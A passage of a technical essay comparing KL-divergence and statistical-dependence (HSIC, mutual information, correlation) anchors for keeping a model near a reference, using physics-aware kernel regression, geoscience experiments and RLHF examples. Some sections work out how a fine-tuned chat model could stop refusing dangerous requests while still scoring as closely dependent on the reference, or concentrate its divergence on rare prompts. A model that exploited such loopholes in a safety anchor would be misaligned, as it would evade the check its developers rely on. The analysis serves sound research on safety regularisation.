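A larger range of predictions raises linear HSIC even if the predictions follow the reference no more closely. The squared-error term normally limits this effect, but both terms grow with the square of the predictions. If μ is negative enough, the HSIC reward grows faster than the squared error and smoothness penalty combined, and the loss falls without limit.

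The four patches of sea make this concrete. Let the four inputs be so dissimilar that K is the identity matrix, and set λ = 0.25. Suppose the observations, measured from their average, are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the patches that the formula rates 1 have one unit more chlorophyll than those it rates 0. The model then predicts −g/2, −g/2, g/2 and g/2 for some gap g, and its loss is

¼ [(g − 1)² + 0.25g² + (μ/4)g²].

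Setting the derivative to zero gives g = 4/(5 + μ), the same answer as the matrix formula.

| μ | Gap that the formula gives | Does it minimise the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | Yes |
| −3 | 2 | Yes |
| −4.9 | 40 | Yes |
| −5 | None | No minimum exists |
| −9 | −1 | No minimum exists |

At μ = 0 the smoothness penalty shrinks the gap to 0.8. A mildly negative μ offsets that shrinkage, but only for variation that follows the reference. At μ = −1 it cancels the shrinkage exactly and the model reproduces the observed gap, so here the anchor improves the fit to the training data.

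When μ falls below −1, the model exaggerates the gap. At μ = −4.9 it predicts a gap of 40, although the gap is 1 in both the reference and the observations. Strengthening a dependence reward of this kind eventually drives the predictions away from both the reference and the data, whereas strengthening a divergence anchor brings the model closer to the reference.

At μ = −5 the squared terms cancel, and the rest of the loss falls steadily as the gap grows. Below −5 the loss curves downwards, so it has a maximum in this direction but no minimum. The closed-form formula still returns a value because the gradient is also zero at the maximum. At μ = −9 that value is a gap of −1, so the model predicts high chlorophyll where the observations are low. HSIC does not detect this error because it squares the gap.

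Cortés-Andrés and colleagues let μ range from −∞ to +∞ and caution that the problem "could be ill-conditioned for high negative values", meaning that small changes in the data could cause large changes in the solution. This happens near the limit, where at μ = −4.9 a change of 0.1 in the observed gap moves the predicted gap by 4. Past the limit there is a more serious problem. At μ = −9 the matrix is easy to invert and the answer is stable, but it doesn't minimise the loss. A researcher therefore has to check that the loss curves upwards in every direction. If K has an inverse, this is true exactly when all eigenvalues of I + λK⁻¹ + (μ/n)C are positive.

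The fairness version doesn't have this problem. With a positive μ, every term in the loss is at least zero, and a minimum always exists. Pérez-Suay and colleagues also derive a bound on the size of their model's weights, equal to the bound for ordinary kernel ridge regression. Their derivation requires that μ not be negative, so it doesn't cover the physics version, which reverses the sign.

### The normalised variant

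HSIC also depends on the width of the kernel on the reference values. Cortés-Andrés and colleagues set this width to the average distance between the reference points. They note that a much larger width makes HSIC approximate a measure of linear dependence, while a much smaller one makes it insensitive to dependence. In work on fairness, Li and colleagues point out that if training can adjust the width, it can lower HSIC without making the predictions any fairer. With a negative μ, an adjustable width would likewise let training raise HSIC without making the predictions follow physics more closely.

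Both groups reduce this sensitivity by replacing C with

C(C + nεI)⁻¹,

where ε is a small positive number. If C stretches some pattern of variation by a factor c, the new matrix stretches it by c/(c + nε). That factor is close to 1 for strong patterns and close to 0 for very weak ones, so the original size of C matters much less.

Li and colleagues show that the normalised penalty measures how much of the predictions' variance a function of the reference alone could explain. In the four-patch example, the reference explains all the variance, which is g²/4. Explained variance can't exceed total variance, so if a dependence anchor multiplies the explained variance directly by μ, the loss has a minimum for any μ above −1, whatever the data. With the original penalty, the limit on μ depends on the dataset.

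The range is still finite because this variant normalises only the reference side, so doubling the predictions quadruples the variance that the reference explains. Normalising both sides would remove most of the advantage of larger predictions, but Li and colleagues show that the resulting equation is no longer linear in the weights, so the closed-form solution is lost. Cortés-Andrés and colleagues accept partial normalisation for the same reason.

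### The penalty as a prior belief

Kernel ridge regression has a well-known probabilistic counterpart, Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Used as a prior, it describes which functions are plausible before any data are observed. Kanagawa and colleagues show that kernel ridge regression gives the same predictions as the mean of this distribution after it is updated on the data, provided that λ in the loss above equals the variance of the measurement noise.

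Li and colleagues prove that adding HSIC amounts to changing the prior. The covariance of the function's values at the training inputs changes from K to

(K⁻¹ + δC)⁻¹, with δ = μ/(λn).

In the four-patch example, δ equals μ, and the prior variance for patterns that follow the ratings changes from 1 to 1/(1 + μ). Functions that follow the ratings become less plausible under the prior when μ = 1, which gives a variance of 0.5, and more plausible when μ = −0.5, which gives a variance of 2. A moderate dependence anchor therefore encodes the assumption that the truth probably varies with the reference, without specifying by how much or in which direction.

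This interpretation holds only when μ is above −1. At μ = −1 the prior variance becomes infinite, and below −1 the formula gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Between −1 and −5 the loss still has a minimum, but no prior of this kind corresponds to it. The model also begins to exaggerate the observed gap as μ falls below −1.

Cortés-Andrés and colleagues interpret the modified prior as though the model had already seen imaginary observations in which f stays constant while the reference varies. This interpretation works for a positive μ, but a negative μ would require imaginary observations with negative noise variance.

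When the probabilistic version is valid, it provides uncertainty estimates for the predictions and lets researchers choose λ, μ and the kernel widths by how probable they make the observed data, instead of testing many combinations on held-out cases. For a dependence anchor, limiting μ to values that allow a valid prior is also more cautious than limiting it to values that allow a minimum.

### The neural-network version

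Cortés-Andrés and colleagues also give a version for neural networks, although their own experiments use kernel regression. An ordinary network trains on the error e = y − ŷ, where ŷ is the column of predictions. They replace it with

e′ = y − (λI + μS̃S̃ᵀ)ŷ,

where S̃ contains the centred reference values. Here λ multiplies the predictions directly, and with λ = 1 and μ = 0 the expression is the ordinary error. The product S̃S̃ᵀ is a linear kernel on the reference values, so in this form the penalty responds only to straight-line relations between the predictions and the reference.

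The modified error e′ can enter training in two ways. If the network backpropagates e′ in place of e, it follows the gradient of squared error plus a dependence penalty, and its predictions can grow without limit when μ is strongly negative. The appendix instead proposes minimising ‖e′‖², which can't fall below zero. A flexible enough network can bring this loss to zero by making predictions ŷ that satisfy (λI + μS̃S̃ᵀ)ŷ = y.

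In the four-patch example with λ = 1, this solution has a gap of 1/(1 + μ). At μ = −2 the gap is −1 and the loss is zero, so training would appear to succeed even though the network had learned to predict the reverse of the observations. Squaring the modified error prevents the runaway growth but turns the kernel method's false solution into a true minimum.

Neural networks are trained by gradient descent and don't need a closed-form solution, so their developers could use a squared-exponential kernel on the predictions. The reward would then have an upper limit, as in the first table, and sufficiently large predictions would always add more to the squared error than to the dependence reward.

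## What each anchor preserves: test cases

A small KL divergence limits how far any of the new model's behaviours can move from the reference's. High mutual information guarantees only that someone could work out the reference's answers from the new model's.

### What a small KL guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on probabilities. If the policy p has a KL of K nats from the reference q on some prompt, then for every set A of possible responses,

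|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ √(K/2).

The set A could be all the responses that contain a phone number, or all the refusals. The limit applies to every such set, so developers can rely on it for qualities such as coherence without defining them. In the earlier three-answer example, the best policy at β = 1 had a KL of 0.34 nats, so no probability could have changed by more than 0.41. The largest actual change was a fall of 0.35 in the probability of answer A.

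The limit loosens quickly as the divergence grows, from 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats to 50 at 0.5 nats and 100 at 2 nats, where it no longer rules anything out. For larger divergences, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which replaces the right-hand side with √(1 − exp(−K)). That gives 93 points at 2 nats, which is valid but of little practical use. Long responses easily reach 2 nats, since a thousand tokens at 0.002 nats each are enough.

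For rare behaviours, the guarantee is stronger than Pinsker's inequality implies. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that when probabilities are small, the KL between two yes-or-no distributions gives much tighter limits. Sorting all responses into harmful and harmless produces such a distribution for the policy and another for the reference. Sorting can't increase the KL, so the KL between these two is also at most K. If the reference gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and K is 0.02 nats, the policy can give one at most 1.2% of the time, whereas Pinsker's inequality would allow 10.1%. The KL on that prompt would have to reach 2.76 nats before the policy could give a harmful answer half the time.

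### What high mutual information guarantees

Suppose the reference gives each of 16 answers equally often across prompts, so its answer carries 4 bits of uncertainty. If the mutual information between the two models' answers is 3.8 bits, knowing the new model's answer leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the reference's. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists a classical result that the best guess has a probability of error of at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. Someone who saw only the new model's answers could therefore guess the reference's answer correctly at least 90% of the time.

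Fano's inequality gives the converse, that low mutual information forces errors. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it with two questions. Is the guess right? The reply resolves at most one bit. If the guess is wrong, which of the other answers is correct? That question arises only as often as the guess fails. For M equally common answers and I bits of mutual information, it follows that

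error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

With 16 answers and 2 bits of mutual information, the best guess is wrong at least 25% of the time. This formula gives no useful limit for yes-or-no answers, but Scarlett and Cevher also give a sharper version. For the "mostly the same" row of the earlier table of 100 questions, where the mutual information was 0.28 bits, the sharper version gives a minimum error rate of 20%, which matches the 20 questions on which the two models disagreed.

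Both results concern the best possible guess, made by someone who knows how the two models' answers correspond. In the "always opposite" row, that person reverses every answer and is never wrong. With 16 answers there are about 21 trillion one-to-one ways to relabel them. Every relabelling keeps all 4 bits, but only one reproduces the reference's answers. A model that wrote the reference's answers in cipher would also keep all the mutual information, but its users would need the key. To find it, they would need many paired outputs from both models, and anyone who can collect those could use the reference instead.

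The guarantee is more useful when another processing step follows the model. Scarlett and Cevher include the data processing inequality, by which no processing of the new model's output can raise its mutual information with the reference's. A later step therefore can't recover lost information from that output alone, but it can correct a reversed sign or a wrong scale by fitting the output to fresh measurements.

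### Four changes to a numerical reference

To compare the anchors directly, let the reference predict a number s that has mean 0 and variance 1 across inputs, and let the new model predict f. Both models add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so each has an output distribution on every input. The KL between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, which here is

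(f − s)² / (2 × 0.5²) = 2(f − s)² nats.

If the new model reverses every prediction, f − s is −2s, which has an average square of 4, and the average KL is 8 nats. The table gives the same calculation for three other changes. In the last row, c is a correction independent of s, with mean 0 and variance 0.25.

| New model | Average KL (nats) | Correlation with s | HSIC compared with f = s |
|---|---|---|---|
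| Inversion, f = −s | 8 | −1 | Same |
| Shift, f = s + 1 | 2 | 1 | Same |
| Doubling, f = 2s | 2 | 1 | 4 times |
| Independent correction, f = s + c | 0.5 | 0.89 | Same |

The correlations are between the centres of the predictions. Including the noise would bring them closer to zero. The HSIC column uses the linear kernel on the predictions, as physics-aware kernel learning does, and assumes a large sample. Since the correction c averages to zero at every value of s, this version of HSIC doesn't detect it.

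Dependence measures are deliberately designed to stay the same when a variable is inverted or shifted. Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, proposed that such a measure should not change under any one-to-one mapping of either variable. For normally distributed variables, he wanted it to equal the absolute value of the correlation, which discards the sign. Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021), in *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence*, set a weaker requirement. For variables that are single numbers, their measure only has to stay the same under shifts, reflections and changes of scale. They reason that changing the unit of measurement shouldn't alter how dependent two quantities are.

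They also warn that "Too much invariance is not necessarily good", and maximal correlation, Rényi's preferred measure, illustrates this. It is the highest correlation obtainable after applying any function to each variable, and it satisfies all of Rényi's postulates. But in a finite sample it is almost always 1, because if no two predictions are equal, some function maps each prediction to its exact reference value. An anchor based on sample maximal correlation would therefore give nearly every model a perfect score.

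In fairness work, it is correct to ignore the sign of a correlation. Cortés-Andrés and colleagues wanted to separate a warming estimate from El Niño. The estimate initially had a correlation of −0.72 with the El Niño index, and +0.72 would have been just as much of a problem. Ignoring the sign becomes a weakness only when developers reverse the penalty to keep a model close to something they trust.

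### Damage or improvement

Inversion is damage whenever the reference is worth trusting, but the other three changes could be damage or improvement. Doubling is an improvement if the reference is a formula that gives half the true concentration, and a shift of 1 is an improvement if the reference is one unit too low. The independent correction cuts the mean squared error from 0.25 to zero if the truth is s + c, but raises it from zero to 0.25 if the truth is s. Neither anchor uses the truth, so each gives the same value in both cases.

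Whether a shift or a doubling matters also depends on why users trust the reference. Neither change affects users who trust only its ranking, but users who issue a flood warning whenever the prediction exceeds 2 would issue far more warnings after either one.

The two anchors rank the changes differently. KL is lowest for the independent correction, but this is the only one of the last three changes that correlation penalises. It is also the only one of the four that can add information the reference lacked, since a shift or a doubling only re-expresses what the reference already predicts. An anchor based on correlation therefore lets developers recalibrate without penalty but penalises them for adding new information. The linear version of HSIC doesn't penalise the independent correction, but it rewards exaggeration.

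Fitting a model to data makes the contrast clearer. Let y be the observations, and choose f to minimise the mean squared error plus β times the average KL. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (y + 2βs) / (1 + 2β).

At β = 0.5 the prediction is halfway between the observation and the reference. The anchor halves every correction in the data, whether a shift, a change of scale or something new, and it also halves errors in the data. If faulty data give y = −s, the model predicts zero everywhere at β = 0.5 and has the right sign for any larger β.

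With an HSIC reward in place of the KL penalty (linear kernels on both sides, μ = −0.5, no smoothness term), the best model for y = s + 1 predicts 2s + 1. It keeps the whole shift but exaggerates the variation that follows the reference. If y = −s, the best model predicts −2s. The reward makes these faulty predictions worse because they depend on the reference as strongly as correct ones would.

Closeness to the reference also implies dependence on it. In this example, an average KL of K nats means that the mean squared difference between f and s is K/2. If K is below 2, their correlation must therefore be at least √(1 − K/2), which is 0.87 at 0.5 nats. At 2 nats there is no such guarantee, because the model could always predict zero. Dependence doesn't imply closeness, because adding a constant to f can make the KL arbitrarily large without changing the correlation.

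### A rule that the reference never breaks

A model that always obeys a rule gives a constant output with respect to that rule. Arató and colleagues note that a constant is independent of every other variable, and Rényi excluded constants from his definition. A dependence anchor therefore can't protect such a rule.

The river simulation always conserves water, so the imbalance in its water budget is 0 in every case. Suppose a new model has imbalances of 3, −2, 5 and 1 in four cases. The reference values are all identical, so every entry of L in the HSIC calculation is 1, and centring turns every entry into 0. HSIC and its gradient are then zero for any predictions, including perfect ones, so the HSIC term does nothing to restore the balance during training. A divergence anchor with the same noise as before gives an average penalty of 19.5 nats.

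Anchoring the components separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in one case the simulation divides 10 units of rainfall into 4 of evaporation, 5 of runoff and 1 of storage. If the new model copies the simulation but makes runoff 20% larger in every case, each of its outputs still has a correlation of 1 with the simulation's, but the parts in this case add up to 11 units instead of 10.

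For a chat model, developers could mix dangerous requests with harmless ones so that the reference's refusals do vary. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and the reference refuses exactly those. If the new model helps with one of the 100 and otherwise behaves identically, the correlation between the two models' refusals falls only from 1 to 0.995, and the mutual information from 0.081 to 0.079 bits. A model that refused all 9,900 harmless requests and helped with all the dangerous ones would still have 0.081 bits of mutual information with the reference.

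Another difficulty is that real language models don't refuse with a probability of exactly 1. Suppose the reference's probability of refusing varies between 99.90% and 99.99% across dangerous requests. A normalised measure such as correlation doesn't depend on the size of that variation. A new model that stretched it 100-fold, to a range of 10% to 19%, would correlate perfectly with the reference while helping with most of the dangerous requests. The KL would be between 5.9 and 7.0 nats on each request.

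Arató and colleagues discuss the mathematical source of this problem. Dividing a variable by ever larger numbers leaves its dependence on the original at 1, but the limit is a constant, which has a dependence of 0. A measure that ignores scale must therefore jump from 1 to 0 at the limit.

A divergence anchor can protect a constant rule, but only on the prompts where developers apply it. If the training prompts contain no dangerous requests, the KL penalty doesn't directly measure whether the model still refuses them. The anchor also preserves the reference's lapses, so if the reference helps with one dangerous request in 1,000, the anchor would carry that behavior over to the model.

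### One disaster in 10,000 inputs

Suppose the new model matches the reference on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 but has a KL of 50 nats on the remaining one. The average KL is only 0.005 nats, which suggests close agreement, but on that one input a language model could always be giving a response to which the reference assigned a probability of about 2 in 10²².

The failure is easy to miss in the average KL, but the penalty during training still applies to it in full. The exact solution for RLHF treats each prompt separately, so good agreement on other prompts doesn't reduce the penalty for diverging on this one. At β = 0.04, the disastrous response becomes likely only if its reward exceeds the normal response's by about 2. A faulty reward model could make an error that large, and because the prompt is so rare, there are few chances to apply the penalty during training.

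A limit on the average divergence is weaker than a penalty on each prompt. The harmful answer discussed earlier needs 2.76 nats to become as likely as not. An average of 0.005 nats would allow this on 18 prompts in every 10,000 if the policy matched the reference on the rest. Controlling only the average, as the adaptive controller of Ziegler and colleagues did, does not prevent the divergence from being concentrated on a few prompts.

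Developers could instead cap the KL on every input. With a cap of 0.5 nats, no behaviour's probability could change by more than 50 percentage points on any prompt, and a cap of 0.02 nats would hold the harmful answer to 1.2%. However, the cap limits good answers as well as harmful ones. If the reference gives the correct solution to a hard problem once in 1,000 tries, the new model can give it at most 13% of the time under a cap of 0.5 nats. Developers also can't check the cap on inputs they don't have.

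Dependence doesn't allow even this, because it has no value for a single input that could be capped. In the numerical example, an error of 5 units gives a KL of 50 nats. If f equals s on every other input and the error falls where s is near zero, the correlation between f and s is still 0.999. One could remove each case in turn and measure how much the correlation changes, but the result depends on the rest of the sample. Doubling the number of ordinary cases would roughly halve the effect of the same error. Capping the error itself would work, but that would be a divergence anchor.

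### Repairs and their costs

**Signed correlation.** The simplest repair is to reward only positive correlation. *New Axioms for Dependence Measure and Powerful Tests* (2024) argues that a measure of dependence should run from −1 to 1, since reversing a variable also reverses the direction of the dependence. In *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher*, Huang, You and colleagues (2022) train image models with a loss of this kind, which is unaffected by shifts and positive rescaling but penalizes inversion.

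Signed correlation works only if developers know whether predictions should rise or fall with the reference. In the ocean data that Cortés-Andrés and colleagues used, the highest ratios of blue to green light occur at the lowest chlorophyll concentrations, so developers who used the raw ratio as the reference would need to reward a negative correlation. Ordinary correlation also misses relations that change direction. In Rényi's example, a variable x spread evenly between −1 and 1 has zero correlation with 5x³ − 3x, even though x determines that quantity completely. Missing such relations matters little for an anchor meant to make predictions rise with the reference.

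**Rank correlation** compares only the order of the predictions. It depends only on the copula, which describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions. *On Nonparametric Measures of Dependence for Random Variables* (Schweizer and Wolff, 1981) proves that strictly increasing transformations of either variable leave the copula unchanged, so they leave rank correlation unchanged too. If s is standard Gaussian and the new model predicts e^s, the ordinary correlation is 0.76 but the rank correlation is 1.

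Rank correlation suits a reference trusted only for its ranking, but it discards all information about the size of the scores. Suppose a reference assigns danger scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 to four requests, and a developer blocks anything above 0.5. A new model with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has the same ranking but would let all four through. Rank correlation is also even less sensitive to a single disastrous error, staying above 0.9998 in the example with 10,000 inputs. Small changes in the predictions usually leave the ranks unchanged, so gradient descent needs a smooth approximation.

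**Dependence given the input's type.** Two models' outputs can be strongly dependent only because both models respond to obvious differences between inputs. If half the prompts are in English and half in French, the outputs of any two models that reply in the prompt's language share one bit of mutual information, even if their answers have nothing else in common.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found an extreme case of this in image models. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, then compared the networks' first-layer features on 20 images using CKA, a version of HSIC rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The random networks scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and its fine-tuned version. This happens because similar images produce similar features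 in the early layers of almost any network.

CKA is computed from a table of similarities for each network. Their correction subtracts from each table the part that a linear regression can predict from the similarity of the raw images. This lowered the random pair's score to 0.43, but the fine-tuned pair's only to 0.72. In a larger test on networks with eight blocks of layers, the corrected measure distinguished all 50 related pairs from random ones at the fourth block. Ordinary CKA distinguished none or 28% of them, depending on how the team made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, neither measure distinguished more than 4%.

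A developer could apply the same idea by measuring dependence separately for each type of prompt. This leaves fewer cases for each estimate, and it stops rewarding behaviour that should differ between types, such as replying in the user's language. It also worsens the problem of constant rules. The reference always refuses dangerous requests, so measuring them separately removes even the weak protection that came from mixing them with harmless ones.

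*Knowledge-Based Regularization in Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2019) penalises a model only when one pair of variables isn't sufficiently more dependent than another pair. In an industrial plant, for example, a sensor's readings should depend more on those from the neighbouring unit than on those from a unit further down the line. A similar anchor could require predictions to depend more on the reference than on an irrelevant variable such as prompt length. The penalty is zero once the difference in HSIC reaches a chosen margin, so it doesn't push the difference any higher. This removes the cause of the runaway predictions that a plain HSIC reward can produce. But inverted predictions can also satisfy the margin, and exaggerated ones can too if the kernel is linear.

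**A dependence anchor with a KL cap.** Combining the two anchors handles more of the test cases than any other repair. In the numerical example, a cap of 0.5 nats keeps every prediction within 0.5 of the reference, which excludes the isolated disaster and any large breach of a constant rule. But a cap this tight already guarantees a correlation of at least 0.87, so the dependence anchor adds little. The cap also forbids a shift of 1 or a doubling on most inputs, and allowing such corrections is the main reason to use a dependence anchor.

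Loosening the cap restores the freedom but weakens the protection. At 8 nats, predictions can differ from the reference by up to 2 units. If s is Gaussian, the model can then double the reference on 95% of inputs, but it can also invert it on 68%, so preventing inversion would require a signed dependence measure. The cap also rules out references on a different scale, such as vegetation cover for a model of leaf area.

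Developers could instead vary the cap by type of input. They might set a tight cap on dangerous requests, where they trust the reference's exact behaviour, and use only a signed dependence anchor where they trust its ranking. They would have to sort inputs into these groups in advance, and the tight cap would not apply to a dangerous request placed in the wrong group.

The table below shows which anchors penalise each change. The cap column gives the share of inputs on which the change would exceed 0.5 nats, assuming s and c are Gaussian. HSIC again uses the linear kernel on the predictions.

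| Change | Average KL | KL cap of 0.5 nats | HSIC | Signed correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, −s | Yes | 80% of inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shift, s + 1 | Yes | All inputs | No | No | No |
| Doubling, 2s | Yes | 62% of inputs | No, rewards it | No | No |
| Shrinking, s/100 | Yes | 61% of inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Independent correction, s + c | Yes | 32% of inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
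| Breaking a constant rule | Yes | Every large breach | No | Undefined | Undefined |
| Error of 5 on one input in 10,000 | Barely | The one input | Barely | Barely | Barely |

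## What the geoscience experiments found

Cortés-Andrés and colleagues tested physics-aware kernel learning on ocean chlorophyll, crops and climate. They rewarded statistical dependence in the chlorophyll and crop studies and penalised it in the climate study.

### Ocean chlorophyll

The ocean data come from SeaBAM, a collection of chlorophyll and reflected-light measurements from 919 stations at sea. The model had to predict chlorophyll, which ranged from 0.019 to 32.79 milligrams per cubic metre, from reflectance at five wavelengths. Four published formulas each served as the reference in turn. Each relates the logarithm of its blue-to-green ratio to the logarithm of the chlorophyll concentration. The older formulas, Morel1 and CalCOFI, use a straight line, while OC2 and OC4 use a cubic curve. OC4 also uses whichever of three wavelengths gives the highest ratio.

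A moderate reward for dependence reduced the error below that of ordinary kernel ridge regression. OC2 and OC4 reduced the error more than the two older formulas did. When the reward was too strong, the error rose again.

The researchers plot prediction error against HSIC in a path diagram, with one point for each value of μ. They divide HSIC by its value at μ = 0, so ordinary kernel ridge regression always has a scaled HSIC of 1. The earlier example with four patches of sea, where the observed gap was 1, gives a small path of this kind.

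| μ | Predicted gap | Scaled HSIC | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.56 | 0 |
| −2 | 1.33 | 2.78 | 0.17 |
| −3 | 2 | 6.25 | 0.50 |

From μ = 0 to μ = −1, HSIC rises while the error falls, which means that the reference and the data agree. As μ decreases further, HSIC keeps rising, but the error rises too. If the reference conflicted with the data, the error would usually rise from the start. The researchers compare references by the lowest error on each path. HSIC is scaled separately for each path, so a scaled value of 2 for both OC4 and Morel1 would not mean that the predictions depended equally on the two formulas.

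The error in this small example falls because the dependence reward offsets the shrinkage from the smoothness penalty, even though the model learns no physics. At every μ in the table, the predictions correlate perfectly with the formula and only their size changes. A similar effect may explain part of the ocean result. The gain would still be useful on new data if the formula carried real information about chlorophyll, but it would not show that the model followed a physical law more closely.

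### Whether the formulas contributed physics

OC2 and OC4 had an advantage in this test because they had been fitted to the same data. O'Reilly, Maritorena and colleagues (1998) developed both in *Ocean Color Chlorophyll Algorithms for SEAWIFS*, where they compared 17 formulas on the 919 stations and calibrated increasingly complex ones to that data. The older formulas may have been fitted to some of the data too, since 303 of the stations belong to the Californian survey that the CalCOFI formula is named after.

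The lower error with OC2 and OC4 is therefore weak evidence that they contain better physics. Holding out some stations wouldn't solve the problem, because the formulas' coefficients already reflect the chlorophyll measured at those stations. A fair test needs new measurements. *SeaWiFS Postlaunch Calibration and Validation Analyses, Part 3* (O'Reilly, Maritorena and colleagues, 2000) describes such a test of OC2. The formula worked well in open water between 0.03 and 1 milligram per cubic metre but tended to overestimate higher concentrations. The team added 255 stations and refitted it. A model anchored to the original OC2 could inherit the tendency to overestimate, and testing it on the 919 stations would reveal little of this bias.

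The formulas also take their inputs from the same five wavelengths as the model, so they add no new observation of the sea, but they can favour a plausible curve when the data allow several. Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues, in *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, prove that a physics-based penalty can make error fall faster as data accumulate, provided the physical knowledge is aligned with the truth.

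A poor reference can also lower error just by reducing overfitting. *Deep Learning with Physics Priors as Generalized Regularizers* (Liu and Chowdhury, 2023) trained networks to follow a chemical reaction and penalised them for breaking an approximate equation. In one case, the mean squared error was 0.0187 with no penalty, 0.0023 with an equation that used a reaction rate of 15, and 0.0067 with one that used a rate of 5. Weight decay, a general penalty on large weights that contains no physics, did better than the second equation, with an error of 0.0036. The search for the best penalty strength gave the second equation about 20 times as much weight as the first, so a large chosen weight does not indicate a good reference. Kernel ridge regression already includes a general penalty like weight decay, so the ocean study at least starts from a reasonable baseline.

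Cortés-Andrés and colleagues set λ and the width of the input kernel by cross-validation, which scores each setting on data left out of the fit, but they say only that the best value of μ depends on the application. They don't state whether the errors in the ocean and vegetation diagrams come from held-out measurements. This matters because every path includes μ = 0, which is ordinary regression, so the lowest error on the path can't be higher than ordinary regression's. Unless the path is flat at μ = 0, a small change in μ in one direction or the other will lower the measured error, even with an irrelevant reference.

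The article does not describe a simple control, which is to repeat the experiment with the formula's values shuffled among the stations. Any gain that remained after shuffling could not come from physics. Camps-Valls and colleagues had earlier found the same advantage for OC2 and OC4, but they used the same 919 stations, so their result is not an independent replication.

Related methods have better rules for choosing the strength. *Uncertainty-Aware Diagnostics for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2025) uses Gaussian process regression to derive a single score for choosing penalty weights and kernel widths without relying on test losses. Takeishi and Kawahara use a penalty that requires one pair of variables to be more dependent than another by some margin. They set the margin from a significance test, for example at the 5% level, but still have to tune the penalty's weight.

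The ocean study also didn't compare rewarding dependence with penalising the squared difference between the model's predictions and the formulas' predictions. It could have done so, because both predict chlorophyll in the same units. Without that comparison, the study can't show which kind of anchor works better.

### Leaf area and vegetation cover

The vegetation study used crops near Barrax in Spain. Field teams measured leaf area index, vegetation cover and leaf chlorophyll, and a satellite instrument recorded reflected light in 62 spectral bands. Cortés-Andrés and colleagues trained one model to predict leaf area while rewarding dependence on cover, and another to predict chlorophyll while rewarding dependence on leaf area. Both models had their lowest error at a negative μ, where HSIC was higher than at μ = 0. Stronger rewards eventually raised the error, as in the ocean study.

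Here the reference does add information, because the teams estimated cover from field photographs and the model could not calculate it exactly from the satellite data. Cover is in effect a second measurement of the same plants, with different errors from the leaf area readings. The gain may therefore come from the extra label during training. A model trained to predict both leaf area and cover would be a useful comparison, because it would have the same information without a dependence anchor.

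The dataset had only 136 points, and 30 of them were bare-soil spectra for which the researchers set leaf area, cover and chlorophyll to zero. Those points make the three quantities vary together even if they are less closely related among the crops. Cover also becomes less informative in dense crops. Fields with leaf area indices of 4 and 6 can both have nearly complete cover, so tying predictions to cover does little to distinguish them.

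### Removing El Niño from a warming estimate

The climate study was about how much of the warming in a simulation came from external causes such as greenhouse gases. Climate modellers estimate this forced response by running the same model many times with slightly different starting conditions and averaging the runs, so that most natural swings cancel out. Cortés-Andrés and colleagues trained a regression to predict the average from a single run, using winter temperatures at 2,592 points on the globe.

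The researchers worried that the regression would rely on El Niño, a natural swing in the tropical Pacific that climate models represent differently. They trained the regression on one climate model, validated it on a second and tested it on a third. On the third model, a positive μ changed the correlation with the El Niño index from −0.72 to 0.03 but reduced accuracy.

This is the only one of the three studies for which the researchers name separate training, validation and test data. It shows that an HSIC penalty can remove most of the correlation even on a climate model not used to train the regression. The researchers argue that the penalty should make the regression robust to errors in how climate models simulate El Niño, but they have not demonstrated this. That would require lower error where El Niño behaves differently, and here the error rose. The experiment also provides little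 evidence about whether reversing the penalty's sign can preserve a useful dependence, since it tested only the removal of an unwanted one.

### Matching distributions instead

Camps-Valls and colleagues tried another kind of penalty when estimating leaf area from satellite data. They had 12,261 real observations and 14,700 simulations from PROSAIL, a physical model of how leaves and canopies reflect light. The average leaf area index was 1.25 in the real data and 2.99 in the simulations.

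Their loss rewarded accuracy on both sets and added a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which uses kernels to measure how far apart two distributions are. The aim was to make the distribution of the model's estimates on real data resemble that on simulated data. Five-fold cross-validation gave these results:

| Training | R² | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.734 | 0.155 |
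| Real data and simulations | 0.806 | 0.133 |
| Real data, simulations and distribution matching | 0.814 | 0.130 |

Adding the simulations accounts for about 90% of the total gain in R², the share of the variation in leaf area that the model explains. Distribution matching accounts for the rest.

Unlike both kinds of anchor in this comparison, distribution matching ignores which prediction belongs to which input. In the four-patch example, the predictions 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 have the same distribution, so the penalty would be the same for a correct model and one that got every patch wrong. The two accuracy terms have to prevent such errors. The leaf area result doesn't show whether distribution matching works better than HSIC, because the tasks, data and references all differ.

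The same group also tested a model that learned how much weight to give the simulations. They fitted Gaussian processes to a dataset with too few high leaf area values. The error was 1.72 with real data, 1.64 with simulations, 1.70 with the two pooled and 1.60 with the learned weight. Learning the weight can reduce the influence of a poor reference, which a fixed anchor cannot do.

### Limiting the learned correction

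Many hybrid models predict f(x) + g(x), where f is the physical formula and g is a neural network that learns a correction. Developers often penalise the average of g(x)². Since g(x) is the difference between the full prediction and the formula's, this penalty is a squared-difference divergence anchor.

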